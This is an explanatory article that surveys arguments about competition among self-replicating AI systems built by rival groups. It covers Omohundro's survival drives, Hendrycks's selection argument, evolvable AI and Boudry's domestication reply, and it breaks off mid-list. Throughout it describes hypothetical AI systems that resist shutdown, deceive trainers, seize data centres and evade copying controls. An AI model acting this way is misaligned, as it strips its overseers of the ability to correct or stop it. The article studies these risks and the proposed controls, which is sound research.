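# Competition among self-replicating AI systems built by rival groups, and what it would leave of human influence

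## What the scenario says

Some researchers worry that companies and governments, each trying to get ahead of the others, could build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that protect, copy and improve themselves. As these systems spread, they would compete with one another, and people would lose the ability to steer what happens. There would be many systems with many owners, and none of them would take over or be able to stop the competition. This differs from the more familiar story about dangerous AI, in which a single superintelligent machine takes over the world.

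The scenario is a chain of five links:

1. Rival groups race to build the most capable AI.
2. They give their systems self-protection, self-copying and self-improvement, because these abilities help them win.
3. They cut human checking of the systems, because checking costs time and a rival that skips it moves faster.
4. The systems begin to compete with each other for computing power, money and energy.
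5. Humans become bystanders. They may be alive and even comfortable, but the large decisions no longer depend on them.

Each step in the scenario can fail separately. Rivals might agree to slow down. Customers might refuse to buy a system they can't switch off, so nobody builds one. Checking might take little effort or improve the product, so even a company in a hurry would keep doing it. AI systems might compete only through buyers' choices, as car models do. Or they might compete fiercely and still need something that only humans supply.

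A chain of five links, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, holds in full only about a third of the time. Nobody has good numbers for the links, though, and multiplying separate estimates will probably give too low a figure, because one pressure can make several links more likely at once. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe such a pressure as an "AI race", in which competition pushes nations and companies both to rush development and to cede control to the systems.

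### The terms

A *multipolar scenario* is a future with several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped groups, none able to dominate the rest. In a *unipolar scenario*, one AI system or one group holds decisive power. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these terms only to futures shaped by superintelligences, which excludes a standoff between human governments that keep firm command of their AI.

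*Self-replication* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. A company running many copies of its own product is ordinary deployment, as when OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. *Self-improvement* means that a system makes itself more capable or builds a more capable successor. A *survival drive* is a disposition to resist shutdown, alteration or replacement, whatever its origin.

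*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system acts the way the people it affects or serves would want. Those can be different people, so an AI sales agent may be perfectly aligned with the seller but not at all with the buyer.

*Oversight* is the human ability to inspect, correct, restrict and stop AI systems. *Leverage* is the ability to change what they do because they need something humans can give or withhold. A town that can't access a data centre's controls has no oversight of the machines inside, but it has leverage if it runs the power station that supplies them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model around one form of leverage, the human choice of which AI systems to restore after a breakdown.

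### Where a survival drive could come from

In the simplest case, developers deliberately design a system to keep running through failures or attacks. A company wants a service that restarts itself after a crash and keeps backups in three countries. An army wants drones that keep operating when the enemy jams the radio link. The developers know they have added these features and could leave them out, though doing so might lose sales or battles.

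AI systems could also develop a survival drive that nobody programmed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves as a means to almost any other goal. By "drive" he means a tendency that will appear unless designers counteract it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, illustrates the argument with a robot that picks whatever action it expects to serve its goal of playing chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it ranks actions that allow the switch-off very low and actions that prevent it higher.

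The same reasoning explains the other abilities in the scenario. The robot has a reason to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game. More hardware would also help, and a copy on another machine could keep playing if the original stopped. The robot would even protect its goal from editing, since a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess.

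Omohundro thought competition adds to the pressure on agents to pursue goals consistently, and that the drives follow from this consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and a rival can take money from them on every leg. Agents with such inconsistent preferences are at a disadvantage in both markets and biological evolution, so agents that face competitors should drift toward consistency.

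For the robot as described, the logic is hard to fault. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, and complained that very smart people kept arguing against it. The disagreement is over how closely actual AI systems resemble the robot. The argument requires a system that can foresee its own shutdown, looks far enough ahead for shutdown to matter, and ranks its actions by their effect on a goal in the world. An ordinary chess program can't foresee its shutdown because it has no representation of its own plug. A designer could also try to write deference to the off switch into the goal. Omohundro wanted careful design of this general sort but had little faith in restrictions placed on a finished system, because a system with a reason to modify itself would look for a way around a ban on self-modification,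 perhaps by building a proxy to do the forbidden work.

Selection is the remaining route, and it needs neither a designer's decision nor a plan inside the machine. For example, a company might run two versions of a scheduling program, one of which happens to copy its settings across the company's servers. That version is more likely to still be running after each outage, and after ten outages it may be the only one left, even though nobody chose it for its durability and the program has no concept of an outage.

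The way to detect a drive depends on which of these origins it has. An engineer can find a designed-in drive by reading the specification. If a system has adopted the drive as a means to something else, somebody has to try to switch the system off and watch what it does. A drive that has spread by selection shows up only in a population over time, and may not look alarming in any single member.

### When natural selection applies

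*Natural selection* is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave unequal numbers of copies. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out these three conditions and pointed out that they mention neither genes nor living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied them to AI, where examples are easy to find:

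- *Variation.* Two companies' coding agents differ in how they plan and in what they aim at.
- *Heredity.* A developer who builds this year's model by modifying last year's carries many of its habits forward.
- *Unequal reproduction.* The cheaper and more accurate agent ends up on a million machines, while its developer retires the poor one.

A *lineage* is a set of AI copies and successors that share inherited traits, such as one model family.

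Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA, a molecule that is not alive and has no goals. When a chemical that hampers copying was present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, after 41 minutes one ordinary molecule becomes about a thousand and one mutant becomes about 1.5 million.

The same paper explains that selection does not need scarcity, contrary to a common assumption. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. In the five-link chain, selection among AI systems could therefore start before they compete for computing power, money or energy, and a glut of computer chips would not prevent it. But Lewontin later called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient, in a 1985 passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution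 and Natural Selection* quotes. So removing any one of them, for instance by making every copy of a model the same, would stop selection.

The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes a *breeder scenario*, in which humans decide which systems to copy, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which systems copy themselves and the open environment decides which persist. Dog breeding is an example of the first, and city rats live in something like the second. Selection works in both settings, but it can favour docility in bred dogs and wariness of people in city rats. Writers on the subject also call AI *domesticated* when humans control its copying and *feral* when it has escaped that control. The line between the two scenarios may be hard to find in practice, which is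 why Rana and Singh (2026) asked for measurable thresholds that regulators could apply, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

### Earlier versions of the idea

An early version of the idea appears in Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. Butler proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and he predicted that they would treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to feed, repair and reproduce them. That need would give people leverage, but Butler saw that the leverage might end once machines could reproduce without us, which people have every interest in helping them do. He ends the letter, with some irony, by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and adds that if this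 is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

A race between rival builders, which is absent from Butler's letter, appears in *Artificial Life* (1990), an essay by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta d'A. Belin that was published in a book the following year. Farmer and Belin expected self-reproducing artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years and thought economic incentives made them unavoidable. They expected humans to shape the organisms' "innate drives" at the outset. Military uses worried them most, because once self-reproducing weapons were in place, a later consensus to dismantle them might come too late.

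Farmer and Belin took an illustration from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which explorers find a planet surrounded by a ring of weapons. Two sides had put up satellites to defend against each other's missiles. Each side learned to jam the other's satellites, so both made their own more autonomous. Because lifting material into space was hard, they also made them self-reproducing. The result was an ecology of hostile machines that the planet could no longer control. The story is fiction and doesn't prove anything about what real governments would do, but a sensible defence ministry might take each of these steps. Farmer and Belin also thought artificial life could turn out to be humanity's most beautiful creation, and they did not assume that a successor species would be a disaster.

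Much of the vocabulary for this scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton could end arms races, and could change which traits are advantageous in a population that was evolving in a bad direction. The great drawback is that if a singleton goes wrong, the whole world does too. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the alternative, a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17* explains that forecasting such a world also requires knowing how the agents will interact.

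### Whose influence

"Humans keep control" can mean that humanity at large has a say, through votes, work, purchases and law, or that only the few people who own or command the AI systems do.

Bostrom's book shows how the second could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. It assumes cheap software and robots that can replace human workers, a rapid introduction, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to roughly what the machine substitute costs, possibly below what a person needs to live on. All income goes to capital, so its owners become very rich and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes in reply, expects machines to keep complementing human labour, though for a different set of people. Those who work well with the machines would grow wealthy and employ many of the others in personal services,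 so most people would still depend on a rich minority.

So even if some humans still command the systems, humanity as a whole may have lost its influence. The owners' position may not be secure either. A chief executive who can't switch off the company's AI without losing to a competitor commands it only in name, and if the five-link chain runs to the end, owners will lose their influence too.

### Four views and four questions

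Hendrycks argues, as do Müller and colleagues, that competition will produce AI systems that push humans aside. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that AI is domesticated and that humans are likely to keep control of its breeding for now. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but disputes how near it is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several rival AI systems would probably be safer for humans than one, because some of them may side with us. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Lo and Zhao cite, describe how humans could gradually lose influence by relying more on AI, even if no AI is hostile.

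Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Are rival groups in fact building systems that copy, protect and improve themselves?
- What does selection do to programs that copy themselves: does it make them more selfish, more useful to people, or merely better at copying?
- Does racing weaken human oversight?
- Would humans keep any leverage over AI systems that compete with one another?

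## The view that competition breeds AI systems that push humans aside

The fullest statement of this view is the 2023 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI. People build AI systems, so it may seem that people can shape them however they like. Hendrycks replies that no builder works alone. If one developer makes a scrupulous system and another makes a ruthless one that earns more, customers and imitators will copy the ruthless one, and the first developer's good intentions will have shaped very little. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

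1. Competition between companies and between countries makes natural selection a leading force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. AI systems will come to outpace humans at almost everything.
4. So the most influential AI systems will be ones that neglect human interests, and humans will lose control of their future.

Selfish behaviour, in the technical sense used here, increases the spread of an organism or program, often at the expense of others, and requires no intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, unknowingly makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Hendrycks applies the term very broadly. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense, even if it did exactly what its buyer asked. In the later overview, Hendrycks and colleagues also count an AI that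 helps people build smarter but less interpretable AI. This broad definition makes it easier to accept that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, because some "selfish" systems would be ordinary labour-saving machines like the combine harvester.

### From competition to selection

Hendrycks explains the role of competition with a story. A company's AI writes targeted adverts from detailed human instructions, and a year passes without a serious mistake. The company decides that checking its work is wasteful and stops. Next it replaces the detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign based on what has worked before. To do such an open-ended job, the AI may need a bank account, authority over other AI systems, and even the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate this much lose business to those that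 do. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and a generation could pass in minutes rather than the decades it takes in humans.

In a second story, Hendrycks imagines a world where selection has little effect on AI systems because they hardly vary. A single well-meaning laboratory, called OpenMind, finds a simple recipe for human-level intelligence and sells it at such a reasonable price that nobody develops an alternative. The intentions of its researchers then shape nearly every capable AI in the world. Hendrycks thinks this highly improbable, since armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, and a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than a single one.

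The paper also cites history as evidence that competition already erodes safety. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its designers had much less insight into its decisions. Large language models then learned arithmetic, coding and instructions for making bombs from text, though their developers had neither planned nor foreseen this. At each step developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance.

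This is good evidence that developers will give up a property that helps keep systems safe, but weaker evidence of selection for selfishness. AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue without being more selfish.

### Why selfish traits would win

In the argument's central example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can, plus a few illegal things, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps.

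Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to shutdown. If an operator has one AI system that is easy to deactivate and another that has become embedded in daily operations, the operator is much more likely to switch off the first, so the second will persist. Deception can also spread without anyone planning it. Trainers reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, they reward it for repeating their mistake.

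These examples hold only if other things are equal, and often they won't be. A business that relies on a law-breaking AI may lose its licence, and a cautious buyer will avoid a product that is hard to remove. The outcome depends on how often the authorities catch offenders, how large the fines are, and what buyers can find out before they buy. Hendrycks argues that competition pushes in this direction, but assumes that the pressure will usually be stronger than these deterrents.

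The premise that AI will outpace humans rests mostly on hardware. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do 11 days' worth of human thinking every second. It could also copy itself perfectly, whereas a new human takes nine months and then about twenty years of schooling and parenting. Humans might improve a mixed team for a while, but Hendrycks compares the later stages to a jury of adults and toddlers, whose variety doesn't make it wiser. The premise needs less defence now than in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that in late May 2026 an AI proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply.

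Doing tasks better is not the same as having more influence. Someone who loses a job to a machine can still vote and own property. Hendrycks relies on the story of the advertising company to link ability to influence. In that story, people hand over one decision after another because their rivals are doing the same.

### Why kinship and reciprocity would not protect humans

One objection is that natural selection has also produced a great deal of altruism. Vampire bats that have fed, for example, regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group. Hendrycks accepts such examples, but he examines the mechanisms behind them and argues that none would protect humans from AI systems far more capable than we are.

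*Reciprocity* means helping someone who may return the favour, or helping in order to gain a reputation that brings help from others. It works only while the other side has something to offer. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to trade. AI systems far more capable than we are might likewise trade favours with each other and ignore us.

*Kin selection* favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. It favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. (Hendrycks's one-line version has the inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Relatedness is close to zero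 between a human and a program, so almost any cost is too high. It is close to one between two copies of the same model, so kin selection would make AI systems favour each other. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we would not want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

*Group selection* is the idea that groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats. For this to protect humans, a mixed group of humans and AI systems would have to outcompete a group made up only of AI systems, which it couldn't do if the humans slowed it down. Competition between groups can also make their members kind to insiders and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

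Hendrycks argues that we could rely on very intelligent AI systems to be more moral only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems choose to act on them. Any of these conditions might fail. For example, an AI that wanted to maximise the total pleasure in the world could conclude that humans take up too much space and energy.

The argument about reciprocity matters most, and it assumes that humans will have nothing AI systems need. If the systems still depend on people for electricity or legal permission to operate, they have a reason to cooperate. The argument from kinship depends on how relatedness is measured. Hendrycks uses biological relatedness for the comparison with cows, but elsewhere in the paper he counts ideas as inherited information, and language models have absorbed an enormous number of human ideas. By that measure, AI systems are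 more closely related to us than cows are. That kinship may not protect us much, though, since human ideas could keep spreading without any humans.

Hendrycks has more hope for mechanisms that people would have to build, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience inside each system, and institutions that restrain selfish systems. He finds flaws in all of them and recommends using several at once.

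### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by Hendrycks's paper. He asked why a paper with such an extreme conclusion contained no formal model, when such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. He also wrote that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent.

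Cowen wanted any model to include the fact that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and few people want a ruthless research assistant. He also wanted it to include the fact that people can use contracts to give AI systems a reason to do the job well, like the contracts economists study between employers and workers. Systems that shirked altogether would lose their investors and so stop spreading.

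The Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population, shows what a model would have to supply. Hendrycks cites the equation to show that Darwinian reasoning extends beyond biology. It can be written as:

change in the average of *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

Here *z* measures a trait, such as how strongly a system resists shutdown, and *w* is the number of copies or successors it leaves, with average *w̄*. The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if resistant systems leave more copies than docile ones. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors, and E is the average over all systems. This term covers anything that changes the trait between generations, including retraining.

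Suppose resistant systems leave 10 percent more copies per generation than docile ones. If the two start out equally common, the resistant ones outnumber the docile ones by more than a hundred to one after 50 generations. But if developers find more than about 9 percent of the resistant copies in each generation and retrain them to be docile, resistance dies out. The Price equation holds in both cases. So Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will happen, but the claim that it will favour selfishness needs facts about buyers, developers and detection rates, which the 2023 paper doesn't have.

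Hendrycks partly answers the point about pleasing people by arguing that what pleases us may not be good for us. TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short videos because users liked them. This is a reason to worry about what people will select, but it falls well short of showing that they will select systems that push them aside. Lo and Zhao have since built a model that answers Cowen's request.

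### Autonomy, survival and data centres

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay that cites Hendrycks, thinks that competition would favour autonomy in particular. Companies fighting for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that their AI systems become more powerful if the systems can act without asking permission. Thousands or even millions of engineers and hackers are changing the code and the instructions, and they share what works. An autonomous system has an advantage because it can seek out the information it needs to learn and is better at deceiving people.

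Bengio adds a step missing from Hendrycks's argument, *wireheading*. The term comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send a pleasurable signal through a wire into its brain. An AI might similarly discover how to give itself the reward that its training was supposed to tie to a task. Its main goal could then be to keep the reward coming, and since a shutdown would end the reward, survival could become more important to it than anything its designers wanted.

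This step is a conjecture, and Bengio states it conditionally. The animal in the experiment keeps pressing the lever until it dies of hunger or thirst. An AI would protect itself only if it could foresee threats to its supply of reward. Bengio's explanation of a survival drive therefore requires the same foresight as Omohundro's, and competition matters because it leads people to build systems with that foresight.

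Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives a simpler example. Two chatbots compete, and one is slightly more self-interested than the other. It takes a few more data centres for itself. The extra computing power makes it smarter, so it can take still more, and the tiny initial difference in self-interest is enough for it to soon leave its rival behind.

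Hinton made the underlying argument in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. As Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, summarised it, competition between superintelligences would lead to survival of the fittest, and whichever system could grab the most resources would become the smartest. This argument assumes that the systems can take resources for themselves. If a company decides which chatbot gets the data centre, a chatbot gains nothing from self-interest unless it also makes money for the company or fools the people in charge.

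In the same lecture, Hinton made a remark that seems to point the other way, saying that digital intelligence does not evolve, which should make it less susceptible to religion and wars (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). Perhaps he meant that AI lacks our evolutionary past but would acquire something similar once superintelligent systems began to compete.

By 2026 Hinton was putting more of the blame on companies. At a conference in New York in late May, he traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, and compared this with the race between companies to build the smartest AI. He expected the race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us", Lichtenberg reports. He said that someone who held stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer, while someone who cared about the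 future of humanity would place many different bets in the hope of developing better beings.

Competition between bands made our ancestors loyal to their own band and hostile to others. If AI companies are like those bands, competition might instead produce AI that is loyal to its company and hostile to the company's rivals, which would be a different danger from AI that pushes humans aside.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that AI researchers are not creating beings, only interactive fiction that predicts the language of real ones. This may be a good reply to Hinton's talk of beings, but it doesn't affect the argument about competition, because selection doesn't require beings, as Lewontin's example of RNA shows.

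Hinton regards the outcome as open. In remarks quoted by the interview site CEO Interviews, he called for "intelligent design of these beings" rather than design by "the invisible hand of economic competition". He also said he had become more optimistic about making AI systems that care about us.

### Evolvable AI

Cowen's objection depends on who decides which systems spread. That question is central to *Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they ask under what technical and ecological conditions this would happen.

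The technical conditions are essentially Lewontin's, and many of the methods needed to meet them already exist. Developers can change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, or merge two models into one, and later versions can keep the result. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's other examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve instructions for language models through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas in machine learning.

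Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge that AI systems still depend on humans to maintain them and that developers' deployment rules prevent open-ended evolution. The self-improving systems that come closest to such evolution run mostly in sandboxes, which are sealed test environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that the three researchers don't go as far as Hendrycks, who claims that market competition already amounts to Darwinian selection.

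Ecological conditions determine whether we get the breeder or the ecosystem scenario. Promptbreeder is an example of the breeder scenario because its users choose the test that the instructions have to pass. In an ecosystem, variants that grab resources or evade restrictions do well, so the paper treats selfish behaviour as the default. It cites evidence from biology and from decades of experiments on digital organisms. According to the paper, the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

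Even so, breeding might not stay safe. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily the animals can be controlled, but AI developers breed for intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the paper warns that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI better at deception and escape.

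The contrast is strong, but it shows only that a more intelligent system would be more able to escape. Escape becomes likely only if the system also has some tendency to try. The paper largely assumes that selection or training will produce this tendency, an assumption Boudry disputes.

The paper describes several ways in which a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem:

- *Too many breeders.* Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. Hobbyists, customers and criminals then all have a say in which versions spread. Boudry replies that a crowd of breeders is still not blind selection.
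- *Later rounds of selection.* A company may select its model for docility, after which a social media platform selects among versions for how long they keep people scrolling, and an attacker selects for the ability to break into computers.
- *Deception.* If a dangerous system can pass as a safe one, the breeder will choose the wrong animal.

Müller and colleagues raised a further problem, with testing, in the July reply to Boudry. As AI systems become more complex, breeders have to judge them by their behaviour, just as a dog breeder judges a puppy without reading its genes. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a thousand tests will almost certainly miss it.

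The systems wouldn't have to be smarter than us to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The bacteria that first produced oxygen by photosynthesis made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life without intending to. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research concludes that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. The examples show that harm doesn't require intelligence, but this conclusion also assumes that nothing, including human defences, would stop the system's growth first.

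### Why AI could evolve faster than living things

The speed of AI evolution matters because people would need time to notice a bad trend and correct it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI could evolve much faster than living things, and that shorter generations are only part of the reason.

AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned. If a model learns a new skill through further training, every copy made from it afterwards has the skill too, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with the blacksmith's muscles. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

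A language model could also change itself deliberately, by identifying an ability that would help it replicate and then writing the code for it. Genetic mutations, by contrast, are random, and most of those that have any effect are harmful.

An AI system might not have to write its own new code. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up genes that an unrelated species has already evolved. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this with an AI that finds useful code on the internet and adds it to itself.

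The argument that AI could evolve faster is convincing, but it doesn't establish which direction the change would take. Copies inherit safety training just as they inherit any other training, and developers can design safety improvements too. Faster evolution is dangerous mainly when people have lost control of the copying or are selecting for the wrong things.

Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions in evolution, the rare occasions when life reorganised at a deeper level, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be the next. Brooks thinks it is too early to say, because the trends the paper cites, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

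### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the danger in uncontrolled reproduction. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". A human would have to approve any step by which an AI system would deploy or host itself. They would also treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, recording where each one came from, and would test systems routinely so that deception brings no advantage.

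People who hold this view call for such strong measures because, they argue, imperfect control selects for AI systems that can get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a filter catches 99 percent of the AI systems that try to copy themselves, the next generation will descend from the 1 percent it misses.

Rana and Singh turn the demand into rules that an inspector could check. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of each system's instructions, memories, tools, adapters and merges. No system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. In their view, regulators should ask whether a system can "become a lineage".

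Absolute control would be very hard when anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost. But the antibiotic comparison also suggests that control can be useful without being absolute. Antibiotics saved many lives while resistance was spreading, and doctors slowed the spread by prescribing them more carefully. Partial control over AI copying might similarly give people more time, although that time could be short if AI systems evolve as fast as the paper predicts.

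## The view that AI systems stay under human breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich grant that AI systems may evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's sense, but they think we can infer very little from this about what the systems will be like. Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and poodles, but breeders decide which poodles have puppies. To predict whether AI will turn out more like the wolf or the poodle, we have to know who does the selecting. So far people have done the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect that people will select for selfishness, even in a fiercely competitive market.

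### More and less Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Products in an ordinary market meet them, since products vary, new models descend from old ones, and buyers make some lines flourish while others die out. Boudry and Friederich therefore use a more detailed framework, the *Darwinian spaces* that the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith described in a 2009 book. Each dimension of such a space is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook cases of evolution. A population far from those cases may still meet Lewontin's conditions, but it may not produce the kind of creature that evolution usually produces. Four of the dimensions matter most for AI.

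Selection needs accurate copies, but not perfect ones. After proofreading and repair, the cells of animals and plants generally make at most one error per ten billion DNA letters copied. A computer can copy a model with no errors. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether new variation would come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes.

An animal inherits from its parents, so family lines branch like a tree. AI companies borrow from their competitors, and anyone can reuse parts of an open model. This mixes the lineages, which makes it harder for selection to favour one over another.

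*Size of changes.* Biological evolution mostly moves in small steps. An AI developer can throw out a design and start again.

Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers partly understand what they are changing. People can also direct selection by deciding which variants to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this more important. A dog breeder, for example, can choose the gentle puppies even though the mutations are random.

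Only human direction of AI evolution gives much reassurance. Bacteria constantly swap genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. A large change in design could make a lineage either less selfish or more so, and accurate copying preserves bad traits as reliably as good ones.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, and in an appendix he treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. But his conclusion that AI will be selfish relies on the effects of blind selection, which shaped wolves, while the definition also covers the deliberate breeding that produced poodles.

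### Breeding for docility

The usual test of domestication in animals is also whether humans control their reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily. For example, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Dog breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think a competitive market could work the same way on AI, provided that customers and regulators want well-behaved systems. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument for the website Human Progress, Boudry points out that companies rush to update a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges people to leave their spouses. Some models have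 become so cautious that customers find them boring.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge the comparison's most important limit, which is that breeders can select for dangerous traits, as they did with fighting dogs. AI systems that an army selects for killing efficiently would be domesticated, because humans control their copying, but they wouldn't be safe.

Domestication is also rarely complete. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at the slaughterhouse. Boudry wants AI developers to do better. His standard is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants only to be eaten, and he argues that an AI should likewise have no instinct for self-preservation.

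Control over breeding may not separate domestic species from wild ones as clearly as Boudry and Friederich's argument requires. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. They argue that such species arose from a wider range of interactions, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from the rest. Domestication also doesn't always last. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review of how animals and plants become feral, domestication can leave a species worse at surviving in the wild, yet many domestic species have returned to the wild, sometimes to people's great frustration.

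### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Dog breeders don't face the pressures of a technology race, so Boudry and Friederich also look at two risky technologies that competing companies and states developed.

Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Passengers care about safety, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Regulators add their own rules. An airline that lets its standards slip can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

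Safety standards for nuclear power rose over the decades, although some early critics had expected competing providers to cut corners. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive.

These cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. They don't show that it will make AI safer, and Boudry and Friederich examine two reasons why it might not:

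- *AI has far more uses.* A regulator can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, and check for each. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause harm. Boudry and Friederich concede that this could make AI hard to regulate. But they expect so many uses to bring many kinds of test and many rules, all of them chosen by people with some foresight, and they don't see why these would favour selfishness.
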